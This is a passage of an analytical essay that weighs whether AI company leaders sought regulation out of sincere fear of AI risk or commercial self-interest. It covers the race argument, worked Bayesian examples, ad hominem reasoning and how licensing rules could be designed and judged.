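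These interests fit the charge of promotion better than the charge of entrenchment. A professor may enjoy the attention a frightening prediction brings, but has no rivals to shut out with a licence. The academics' warnings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people talked about extinction only to create a cartel, but weaker evidence against the idea that people in AI like to think their field is the most important in the world.

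### Large companies that did not join in

CIO Dive reported that Amazon had no signatories on the extinction statement when it appeared. Neither did Hugging Face, then Amazon's partner in generative AI. No Meta or IBM employee was among the first 50 names on the list. But IBM testified beside Altman, and in July 2023 Amazon and Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

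| Company | Main business in 2023 | Public position in 2023 | Likely effect of a licence for advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising, while giving its Llama language models away | Its chief AI scientist dismissed fears of extinction and defended open models | It could stop Meta from publishing its best models |
| Amazon | Online shopping and renting out computing power | No signatories, but voluntary commitments | It could cost Amazon customers who train models, or strengthen the largest of them |
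| IBM | Software and services for other businesses | Opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI | Little, unless IBM built models above the threshold |

All three were much larger than OpenAI or Anthropic and could have paid for lawyers and safety tests more easily. If big companies call for regulation because they can afford it, these three should have asked first. They did not, so that theory explains their behavior poorly.

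The evidence better fits a narrower theory, that a company will ask for licences if it leads in advanced models and sells access to them instead of publishing them. OpenAI fits this well. Meta fits too, because it published its models and opposed licensing. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and two of its senior executives signed the extinction statement.

But sincere concern would produce nearly the same pattern. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic already took the danger of AI seriously when they started the companies, and they kept control of their models partly because they thought open release was risky. Meta, Amazon and IBM were founded for other reasons. The companies therefore differed in their leaders' beliefs as well as their interests, and comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

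Silence is also poor evidence of what a company's leaders believed. An Amazon executive who was frightened of AI might have said nothing because his lawyers worried about liability.

### The accusers' own interests

Yann LeCun had as clear a commercial interest as the men he accused of seeking regulatory capture. His employer, Meta, wanted to publish its models, and fear of AI could have led to laws against doing so. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. In 2023 the other two, neither of whom worked for a technology company, warned about extinction, while LeCun dismissed the risk. Three people are far too few to prove that employment shaped their views, and LeCun may have joined Meta because he already believed in open research.

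Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and his firm invests in start-ups, some of which would have had to pay to comply with any rules on AI. Andrew Ng, who accused large companies of spreading fear to avoid competing with open-source AI, ran a fund that creates AI start-ups. Both men could sincerely believe that the danger was exaggerated. But this belief is a more obvious candidate for motivated reasoning than the executives' fear. Like the heavy caffeine users in Kunda's study, people who profit from freely available AI have a motive to doubt that it is harmful.

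Their interests don't make their arguments wrong. LeCun's employer has no bearing on whether he is right that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. His opinion of Altman's motives deserves less trust, because he offered little evidence for it and his employer stood to benefit if legislators believed him.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, who made the charge of diversion, are harder to discount because they had no advanced open model to protect from licensing requirements. People who study present harms do compete with AI safety groups for grants and legislators' attention, but academics and safety groups on the other side had roughly the same kind of stake.

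## Why the two readings are hard to tell apart and what would separate them

In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each had reason to ask for regulation, whether out of fear of AI or self-interest. Congress was not close to passing a binding rule, so none of them had to choose between safety and his business when he asked. To tell the two motives apart, observers would need to see whether the three still supported regulation when it no longer served their business interests.

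### What a strategist would copy

An executive has more influence over legislators who think he is sincere, so one with strategic motives has good reason to act as a sincerely concerned executive would. He would sign the same statements and hire the same kind of safety staff. If critics announce that some act would prove sincerity, he learns what to imitate next. He will stop only when an act would harm his interests more than a reputation for sincerity would help them, and outsiders often can't see how great that harm would be.

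Anthropic provided an example soon after it sold shares to the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, described several voluntary steps, including moving the start of pretraining for the company's next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then, but smaller research projects continued meanwhile (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

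A believer might well make this sacrifice. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before (Reuters, cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). If investors reward caution, a strategist will be cautious too. The rise may also have had another cause. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace software it had bought from others, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. Even with a public share price, it is hard to tell whether the delay cost Anthropic's owners anything.

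In another, less burdensome step, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, while Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Either a sincere or a strategic executive might do less alone than he asked all companies to do together.

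### Explaining away the evidence

People who have already made up their minds can fit almost any new fact into their view. When Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026, Quartz wrote that it read partly as a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha expected critics to say that Amodei was protecting his market position, and answered, "I don't buy it." Ojha thought Amodei felt obliged to describe what he believed was coming. Opinions on Amodei's September essay varied even more. Alberto found some people who dismissed it as marketing before the share sale and others who thought that slowing down was nowhere near enough.

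Critics also changed their explanation when Anthropic's competitive position changed. In September, Karpf pointed out that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. By late November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Freedom Bunker quoted a joke that Google might be about to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and that Amodei therefore wanted the government to stop it. Both explanations could be right, because a leader can gain from freezing the race and a company losing its lead can gain from slowing the new leader. But if a critic would have suspected Amodei whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, Anthropic's position gives that critic no evidence about his motives.

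Defenders can also explain either position as sincere. If an executive supports a bill, they say he is afraid of AI, and if he opposes it, they say the bill was badly drafted.

If 90 in 100 self-interested executives would ask for a strict law, only 10 in 100 would not. So a critic who treats the request as a sign of self-interest has to treat its absence as a sign of concern. Readers can test their own views by writing down, before the next bill appears, what an executive could do that would change their minds.

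### The company and the man

Most of the evidence concerns what companies did, which is an imperfect guide to what their chief executives believe. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, was the work of lawyers and bankers as well as Amodei. Nearly a third of its 335 pages describe risks, though CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

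In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the filing played the danger down to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He summarized the core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wrote a month later that full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, was "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The plan is compatible with his statement if Anthropic automates most of the work and keeps people in charge of it. Still, investors reading the filing would have formed a rather different idea of how worried Amodei was than readers of his essays.

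A company's conduct is better evidence of an executive's motives when he controls the company. Amodei and his co-founders largely control Anthropic, so its choices are better evidence of his motives than Google's choices are of Hassabis's.

### The race argument, premise by premise

Many people outside the companies find it odd that anyone would build a machine that he thinks might kill everyone. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the biggest developers, while environmental activists are hostile to the companies they worry about. The race argument is the usual answer. It needs five premises:

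1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. The danger depends on how carefully the builder works.
3. This company is more careful than the ones that would otherwise lead.
4. The company's care reduces the danger by more than its competition increases it.
5. The competitors can't agree to stop or slow down together.

In 2015 Altman already accepted the premise that somebody will build AI, and in January 2026 Amodei called humanity's passage to such power "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Many people are certainly trying to build it, but worldspiritsockpuppet, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people may hurry even when speed isn't in their selfish interest. If they are hurrying because they wrongly believe it is, someone might persuade them to slow down. An essay in TIME compares the argument to a classic arms race, in which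 both sides pay for more weapons and neither gains an advantage. The comparison fails if the weapon is likely to kill whoever finishes it first, because winning then brings no advantage.

Amodei defends the second premise at length. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he trusts himself to notice if it can't. This matters because a careful developer gains little by building AI before a careless one if it doesn't know how to control what it builds.

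*Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions whether it matters who wins, even if the machine obeys the winner. It argues that in a world of unimaginable abundance, ordinary worries about a leader, such as whether he would overregulate small businesses, would no longer matter. This is a fair answer to people who want their own party or country to win, but a weaker one to people who fear that the winner will be cruel.

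The third premise is the most convenient for a founder. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a safe path. Both started companies that added to the competition. Both could be right, since OpenAI may be more careful than Google and Anthropic more careful than OpenAI. But the founders were judging their own carefulness, and the students in the bargaining experiments were biased even about a motorcycle accident once they had a side.

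Amodei partly concedes the difficulty with the fourth premise. He says Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices, rather than to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. He writes that this approach works best for a leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

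Invented numbers show what the fourth premise requires. Suppose a careless company without serious competition would run a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful founder then starts a rival company, and the competition makes both hurry. The careless company's risk rises to 35 per cent, and the founder's is 20 per cent, though with more time he could have kept it to 10. If he has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 27.5 per cent. If his chance is one in four, it rises to about 31 per cent. Joining reduces the risk only if his chance is better than one in three, and founders tend to be optimistic about their chances.

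The fifth premise is the easiest to ask an executive about. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join. "I think so," he answered, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the writer Robert Wright. Someone who builds AI only because others would build it should give this answer, although it doesn't commit the speaker to anything.

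Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be made safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would refuse even that, his case for building AI depends mainly on its benefits and his confidence in safety, and less on the race with authoritarian states than it seems.

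Amodei (2026) also gives a reason for rejecting the 2023 pause that does not mention rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the pause "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this argument, he should have favoured slowing down once the models became worth studying. He did, which counts in his favour. But he gave this reason three years later and may have come up with it afterwards, and he still wanted a slowdown that would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

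### What the race does not excuse

The race argument can justify building AI, raising money for it and refusing to pause alone. But someone who sincerely accepts it should also want a law that binds his rivals, since only such a law would let him slow down without falling behind. The argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose rules that apply to every company.

Competition with China makes the two readings harder to tell apart, because an American law can't bind a Chinese company. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to outrace it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lawfare published a critique of the idea that America must win such a race at all costs. An executive who was sincerely concerned about AI could still oppose a ban like the one that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed for AI too powerful to control, if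 he expected China to go ahead. China would be a weaker reason to oppose a modest duty such as publishing a safety plan. OpenAI mentioned China in its letter against California's SB 1047, so the race explains part of its opposition, but the bill's duties would have slowed the company only a little.

The race also doesn't justify an executive skipping his own company's safety board, as Mira Murati's testimony suggests Altman did. Nor does it justify telling the public that the danger is smaller than he believes it is, or moving faster than he must to keep up. Amodei's six-week delay was more than the argument strictly requires, since no rival had agreed to match it.

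### A worked calculation

A hypothetical executive has a record like Altman's. He signed the extinction statement and had published an early essay asking for regulation, but his company later lobbied against a binding rule. When he asked for regulation in 2023, the decisive motive may have been concern or strategic interest, or either may have been enough alone. The example leaves out the case in which he needed both motives. All its figures are invented.

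| Evidence | Probability if concern was decisive | If interest was decisive | If either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| He signs the extinction statement | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| He had published an early essay asking for regulation | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| His company lobbies against a binding rule | 50% | 90% | 70% |

An observer updates on a piece of evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the figure in its column, then scaling the results to add up to 100. An observer with no initial preference gives each hypothesis about 33 per cent. After the signature, the three products are 31.7, 30 and 31.7, which scale to 34, 32 and 34.

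| | Concern was decisive | Interest was decisive | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the signature | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| After the essay | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| After the lobbying | 34% | 19% | 47% |

The signature does little to separate the two readings. The essay is strong evidence against the idea that strategic interest was decisive, but it can't show whether sincere concern was necessary, since an executive with both motives would have written it too. The lobbying helps answer that question because safety and profit favored different positions.

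At the end, there is an 81 per cent chance (34 plus 47) that concern alone would have been enough, and a 66 per cent chance (19 plus 47) that interest alone would have been. The executive's defenders and critics could therefore both be right about the motive they emphasise, if mistaken in thinking that it rules out the other.

An observer's initial assumptions matter as much as the evidence. A trusting observer might begin by assigning a 70 per cent chance that concern was decisive, 10 per cent that interest was, and 20 per cent that either would have been enough. After the same three pieces of evidence, he puts the chance that interest was decisive at 5 per cent. A suspicious observer who begins with 10, 70 and 20 per cent ends at 51 per cent, and both have reasoned correctly. The suspicious observer would reach the trusting one's conclusion about interest only with further evidence that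 was about 18 times as likely to come from an executive whose concern was enough to move him as from one who acted for gain.

The result also depends on the guesses in the table. If a self-interested executive were 20 per cent likely to have written the essay, instead of 10, the neutral observer would end up with a 32 per cent probability of self-interest instead of 19.

People often make the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. If a defender does this with Altman's two essays of 2015 and his joke about the end of the world, and takes each to be three times as likely from a worried man as from one moved mainly by interest, the chance that interest was decisive falls to 2 per cent before the lobbying is considered. Counting a single essay gives 14 per cent. But a man who has written one essay about AI will probably write another and talk about it in interviews, whatever his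 main motive later turns out to be. If each further item is 90 per cent likely from a worried man and 80 per cent likely from one moved mainly by interest, the chance that interest was decisive is about 11 per cent.

Critics can make the same mistake with OpenAI's lobbying. A single decision to resist strict rules could explain the company's positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and relief from state laws, as well as Altman's 2025 testimony. If each of the four is 1.8 times as likely to come from a self-interested executive as from a frightened one, critics who count them as independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds of self-interest by more than ten.

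### Evidence that would discriminate, from best to worst

The best evidence would come from situations in which sincere and strategic executives would act differently, and a strategic one could not imitate a sincere one without a substantial sacrifice.

| Evidence | What the concern reading predicts | What the strategic reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal documents on why the company chose a policy | Staff compared rules by how much danger they would remove | Staff compared rules by their effect on rivals and current products |
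| 2. Support for a rule that hurts his company more than its rivals | He supports it if it would work | He opposes it, or backs it only when it can't pass |
| 3. Conduct after the interest disappears or reverses | He keeps asking for regulation | He stops asking, or asks for something else |
| 4. Private statements against interest | He admits his fear to people who would rather not hear it | He is calm in private, or calls the warnings useful |
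| 5. Forecasts and personal decisions | His forecasts are steady and his plans allow for disaster | He makes frightening forecasts in public and plans as if they were false |

Internal documents could give the most direct evidence of why an executive preferred one rule to another. No public document explains why Altman asked for licensing instead of, say, a law that made it easier to sue AI companies. His 2022 email about deterring competitors is about releasing a model. Better records may exist for 2026, since Altman said in September that slowing frontier AI development had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Any notes of those discussions would show whether people talked about danger, rivals or both.

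Internal company documents could also mislead. An employee who wants a safety rule may win over the sales department by saying it will hurt competitors, and his memo would later look like evidence that the company's motive was strategic. A lawyer who expects a court to see the file may emphasize safety whatever the company's motive.

Support for a rule that would hurt an executive's own company would be nearly as good evidence, but none of the three men's proposals is a clear case. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and his waiting period would fall on whichever of them made a much more capable model, which would hurt Anthropic while it led. But Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder whom Freedom Bunker quoted, thought rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". Amodei also wants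 to keep controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres, which would burden his Chinese rivals and do little harm to Anthropic.

Hassabis told Axios that the rules he proposed should cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. They would therefore burden Google no more than its rivals, and he expected being tested to be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

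A company's support for a law is also weaker evidence of sincere concern if the company can comply mostly on paper. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic would give regulators one document and use a different one "for real".

How an executive acts after his interests change is weaker evidence of his motives than his support for a rule that would hurt his company, because several things usually change at once. The clearest test would be for an executive to leave his company and sell his shares, but none of the three has done so. Washington's turn against regulation in 2025 was a partial test. Altman dropped his call for licensing, while Amodei kept asking for rules.

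Anthropic took a larger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation the next month. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could harm its reputation and drive away customers.

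The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they fear extinction, because their objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons are separate from that fear. The refusal may also have brought in business. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after. Even an executive who sold all his shares might keep warning partly out of pride, since he would look foolish if he stopped.

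Private statements against interest exist, but few were made to an investor or partner who wanted the company to go faster, which is where they would reveal most. The closest example is a later account that Hassabis told Peter Thiel about the existential threat. Jacob Coxon's report that executives admit to more fear in private is useful, though he named nobody. A private confession of fear can also make an executive look good to an employee who is frightened too.

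Forecasts and personal decisions come last because they are evidence of belief but not of motive. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says AI might have an enormous effect within a decade, but admits that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". An accurate forecast would show good judgement, but an executive acting out of strategic interest could have that too.

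The public knows less about how the three men have arranged their own lives around the risk, and knowing more might not reveal much about their sincerity. A man who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent still sees an 80 per cent chance that he will need a pension, so he would save for one much as anybody else would.

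## Whether motive matters in judging the proposals

It may be impossible to be sure why Altman, Amodei and Hassabis asked for regulation, but legislators may not need to know. Congress could have decided in 2023 whether to license advanced AI without judging Altman's character.

### The argument that motive is irrelevant

Whether an AI model could help someone make a virus depends on the model, not on whether the person giving the warning runs an AI company. Likewise, a law enforced in the same way has the same effects whoever proposed it. On this argument, executives' motives are no reason to disbelieve their warnings or reject the rules they propose.

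An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who makes it. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, notes that logic textbooks usually treat this as a fallacy, including when the argument attributes a person's position to self-interest or bias. Critics of the executives argue this way if they conclude from "Altman would profit from a licence" that AI is not dangerous or that a licensing law would be bad.

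Hitchcock denies that there is any such fallacy. In *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012), the philosopher Douglas Walton accepts that personal attacks are dangerous in argument, but says that questions about character and motives are sometimes legitimate and relevant.

*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a mother who tells her child not to smoke because it is unhealthy. The child replies that she smokes too. Her smoking doesn't make her argument worthless, since she may have good evidence about lung disease, but it does give the child a reason to doubt her sincerity. She might then explain that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive. An executive who builds AI while calling it dangerous can similarly use the race argument to explain the apparent inconsistency.

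Two of Walton's questions for judging such attacks are useful here: whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility, and whether the critic concludes that the speaker deserves less trust or that his claim is false. A speaker's motive can be a reason to trust him less, but it is hardly ever a reason to conclude that his claim is false.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses a harsher attack, that someone's situation makes it inappropriate for him to take a certain view at all. A critic who thinks AI executives should have no say in AI law makes this attack. If the senators had agreed in May 2023, they would have lost the only witness who knew how OpenAI had tested GPT-4.

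Marc Andreessen accepted most of the irrelevance argument in his 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, writing that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He then questioned the motives of people who fear AI, which he said he would not normally do, on the grounds that their position was extreme and impossible to test. He suggested that some people who build AI confess guilt to claim credit for important work, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that worry about AI had become a cult. None of these suggestions bears on whether AI is dangerous, and an opponent could dismiss Andreessen's optimism just as easily by pointing to his investments.

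### Testimony that listeners can't check

The irrelevance argument works best when listeners can examine the evidence for themselves. In July 2023 the senators had not seen the experiments behind Amodei's account of Anthropic's research on biological weapons and could not repeat them, so they had to decide how far to believe him. A jury must make the same decision about a witness to a crime, which is why Walton thinks it is often reasonable for a lawyer to attack a witness's credibility.

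Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI models will soon help people make such weapons. A frank expert would report the danger 95 times in 100 if it were real and 5 times in 100 if it were not. If this expert warns him, the senator should raise his estimate to 89 per cent. An expert who would profit from alarm might also report a real danger 95 times in 100, but report an imaginary one 50 times in 100. A warning from this expert should raise the senator's estimate only to 45 per cent.

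If the expert would raise the alarm whatever he had found, the senator has learned nothing from the warning and should keep his estimate at 30 per cent. He should not lower it, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety. People who dismiss the danger because an executive warned of it make this mistake.

It also matters whether a claim serves the witness's interest. In May, Altman told the senators that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability, which any chief executive would like to say about his product. Amodei reported a hazard in the kind of product his company sold. That was less obviously good for business, though it supported his call for tests that Anthropic was well placed to pass. A senator therefore had reason to discount Altman's claim more heavily than Amodei's, without deciding whether either man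 was generally honest.

Once other people repeat a company's tests, a senator can rely on their results and needs to know much less about the executive who described them. If a government laboratory had confirmed Anthropic's findings, Amodei's motive for reporting them would hardly have mattered.

### Promises that nobody enforces

A legislator who relies on an executive's voluntary promise has to guess whether the executive will still want to keep it when it becomes expensive, and knowing the motive behind the promise helps somewhat with that guess.

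Altman gave the senators several assurances that no law required him to honour. When Senator Hawley worried that companies would use AI to capture people's attention for advertisers, Altman answered that OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model". When Senator Booker later asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never," according to Hendrix, though he added that he liked charging for subscriptions. The senators therefore could not treat his first answer as a commitment, since it only expressed a preference.

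Altman's statement that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months was also weaker than it sounded. Commenters on *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post, pointed out that having no plans to do something differs from planning not to do it, and that neither is a strong commitment. They also noted that confirmation of work on GPT-5 came on 13 November 2023, three days before the six months ended. This did not break a promise, since Altman had only described OpenAI's plans.

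Even a sincere executive may fail to keep his word. He may give in to pressure, as OpenAI's managers seem to have done over the computing power they promised to a safety team. He may also lose his job. Marcus warned the senators that however good Altman's values were, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". If a promise is important, legislators can turn it into a legal duty with a penalty. The duty still binds the company after a sincere executive leaves, and the penalty gives a selfish one a reason to comply.

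### Where to look for self-serving details

Legislators can use an executive's motive to decide what to check, much as tax inspectors can check the accounts of someone with a reason to cheat but can't fine them for having that reason. If Altman stood to gain from a licence, legislators had reason to read certain parts of his proposal more carefully, but they still needed to find a fault in the proposal itself.

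Altman asked for a licence that an agency could withdraw, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements". Under registration, a developer only has to tell the agency what it is doing, while under licensing it has to wait for permission. If the final law had required only registration, OpenAI could have supported regulation in public without giving anyone the power to refuse it permission. But Altman may just have been leaving the choice to Congress.

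Altman preferred to define the licensing threshold by what a model could do, not by the amount of computation. This makes sense for safety, since a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. It would also give companies more influence over who needs a licence, because an agency can count chips fairly easily but may depend on the developer to find out what a new model can do. A legislator who noticed this could keep Altman's measure but require outside experts to run the tests.

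### The same licence from two people

Once a bill's text is final, its author's motive is irrelevant to judging it. Suppose a senator receives two identical bills, each requiring a licence for AI work above the same threshold. Altman wrote one, and the other is by Yoshua Bengio, who also asked the Senate for licences in 2023 but had no AI company to protect. Voting for Bengio's bill and against Altman's would be inconsistent, since both would bind the same companies and prevent the same harm.

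But neither man gave the Senate a finished text. Altman told Senator Ossoff that the capabilities requiring a licence were "up to you all to decide", then offered to send the senator's office some suggestions. Ossoff would need advice on where to set the threshold, and the people who knew most about the next generation of models worked for the companies building them. Ossoff would be right to trust such advice more if it came from Bengio, although Bengio might know less about what OpenAI was about to release.

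Motive may also make no difference to the senator's vote. A licence that would cost the country 10 units, and prevent 100 units of harm if the danger is real, is worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. He should vote for it whether he puts that chance at 89 per cent after hearing the frank expert, puts it at 45 per cent after hearing the interested one, or leaves it at 30 per cent because he ignored both. If the licence would cost 60 units, the chance must be above 60 per cent, so he should vote for it only after hearing the frank expert. The motives of witnesses therefore matter most when a rule is expensive and the case for it rests on their word.

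### What a legislator can judge for himself

A legislator can answer many of the important questions about a licence without knowing why anyone proposed it.

| Question | How he can find out | What Altman said at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need a licence? | Apply the definition to real companies and models | Those above a threshold, but not for the models of the time |
| Who sets the threshold, and who can change it? | Read which body has the power and whether it must publish its reasons | Legislators should decide, and a threshold based on computation would have to change over time |
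| What does compliance cost? | Get estimates from large and small developers and from independent testers | He gave no figure, but warned against burdens that only a large company could bear |
| Who may appeal? | Check whether outsiders can challenge a decision as well as applicants | He did not raise the subject |
| Can the agency do its job? | Compare its budget and scientific staff with those of the companies | He offered to recommend qualified people |

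If only applicants can appeal licensing decisions, a court may correct the agency when it wrongly refuses a licence, but nobody can challenge a licence it granted too easily. That would suit companies with good connections to the agency. Legislators could let independent scientists or rival developers appeal too, though rivals might then use appeals to delay each other.

Senator Blumenthal was most worried about whether an agency could do its job. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed that the companies pay for inspections, such as random or periodic audits, and asked for mechanisms to make them comply. A legislator could judge Blumenthal's concern and Marcus's proposals without deciding whether Altman was sincere.

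Legislators can't tell from the text of a bill whether a company has withheld an alarming test result, knows of a cheaper and safer rule it hasn't mentioned, or will still support the law when an official tries to stop its next product. Knowing the executive's motive would help with all of this, but legislators can also reduce their need to know it. At the hearing, Marcus suggested an enforcement body with the power to examine AI systems and their training data and to run its own tests. Such a body would be more likely to find a hidden result than a senator trying to judge an executive's character.

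### Trusting a sincere person too much

People can also accept a proposal because they like the person who makes it, which is an ad hominem argument in reverse. There were signs of this at the May hearing. After Altman listed the rules he wanted, Kennedy asked him, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" (Fox News). Altman said that he loved his current job, but he offered to recommend other people. Kennedy may have been joking, but Altman's offer was apparently serious, and critics of the licence feared a regulator chosen by the company it regulates.

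Booker told Altman he believed in Altman's values. Blumenthal complained that many industries say they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", but said he sensed that these witnesses' willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic". Hawley was less trusting. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he did not exempt the agency Altman had asked for.

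An executive who sincerely fears AI can still propose a bad rule. He may set the threshold too high because he underestimates the models his company already sells, or accept a large loss of competition because it seems trivial beside extinction. He also has less reason than a cynic to look for ways the rule benefits his company, since he doesn't think he is seeking an advantage. Sincere people outside the companies can make the same mistakes.

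Impressions of sincerity can also change. Marcus, who vouched for the sincerity of Altman's fears at the hearing, later became one of his harshest critics. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he wrote that a central theme of his newsletter was that Altman should not be trusted. If Congress had passed a licensing law in 2023, Marcus's change of mind would not have made the law better or worse. It would have mattered only where the senators had relied on Altman's word.
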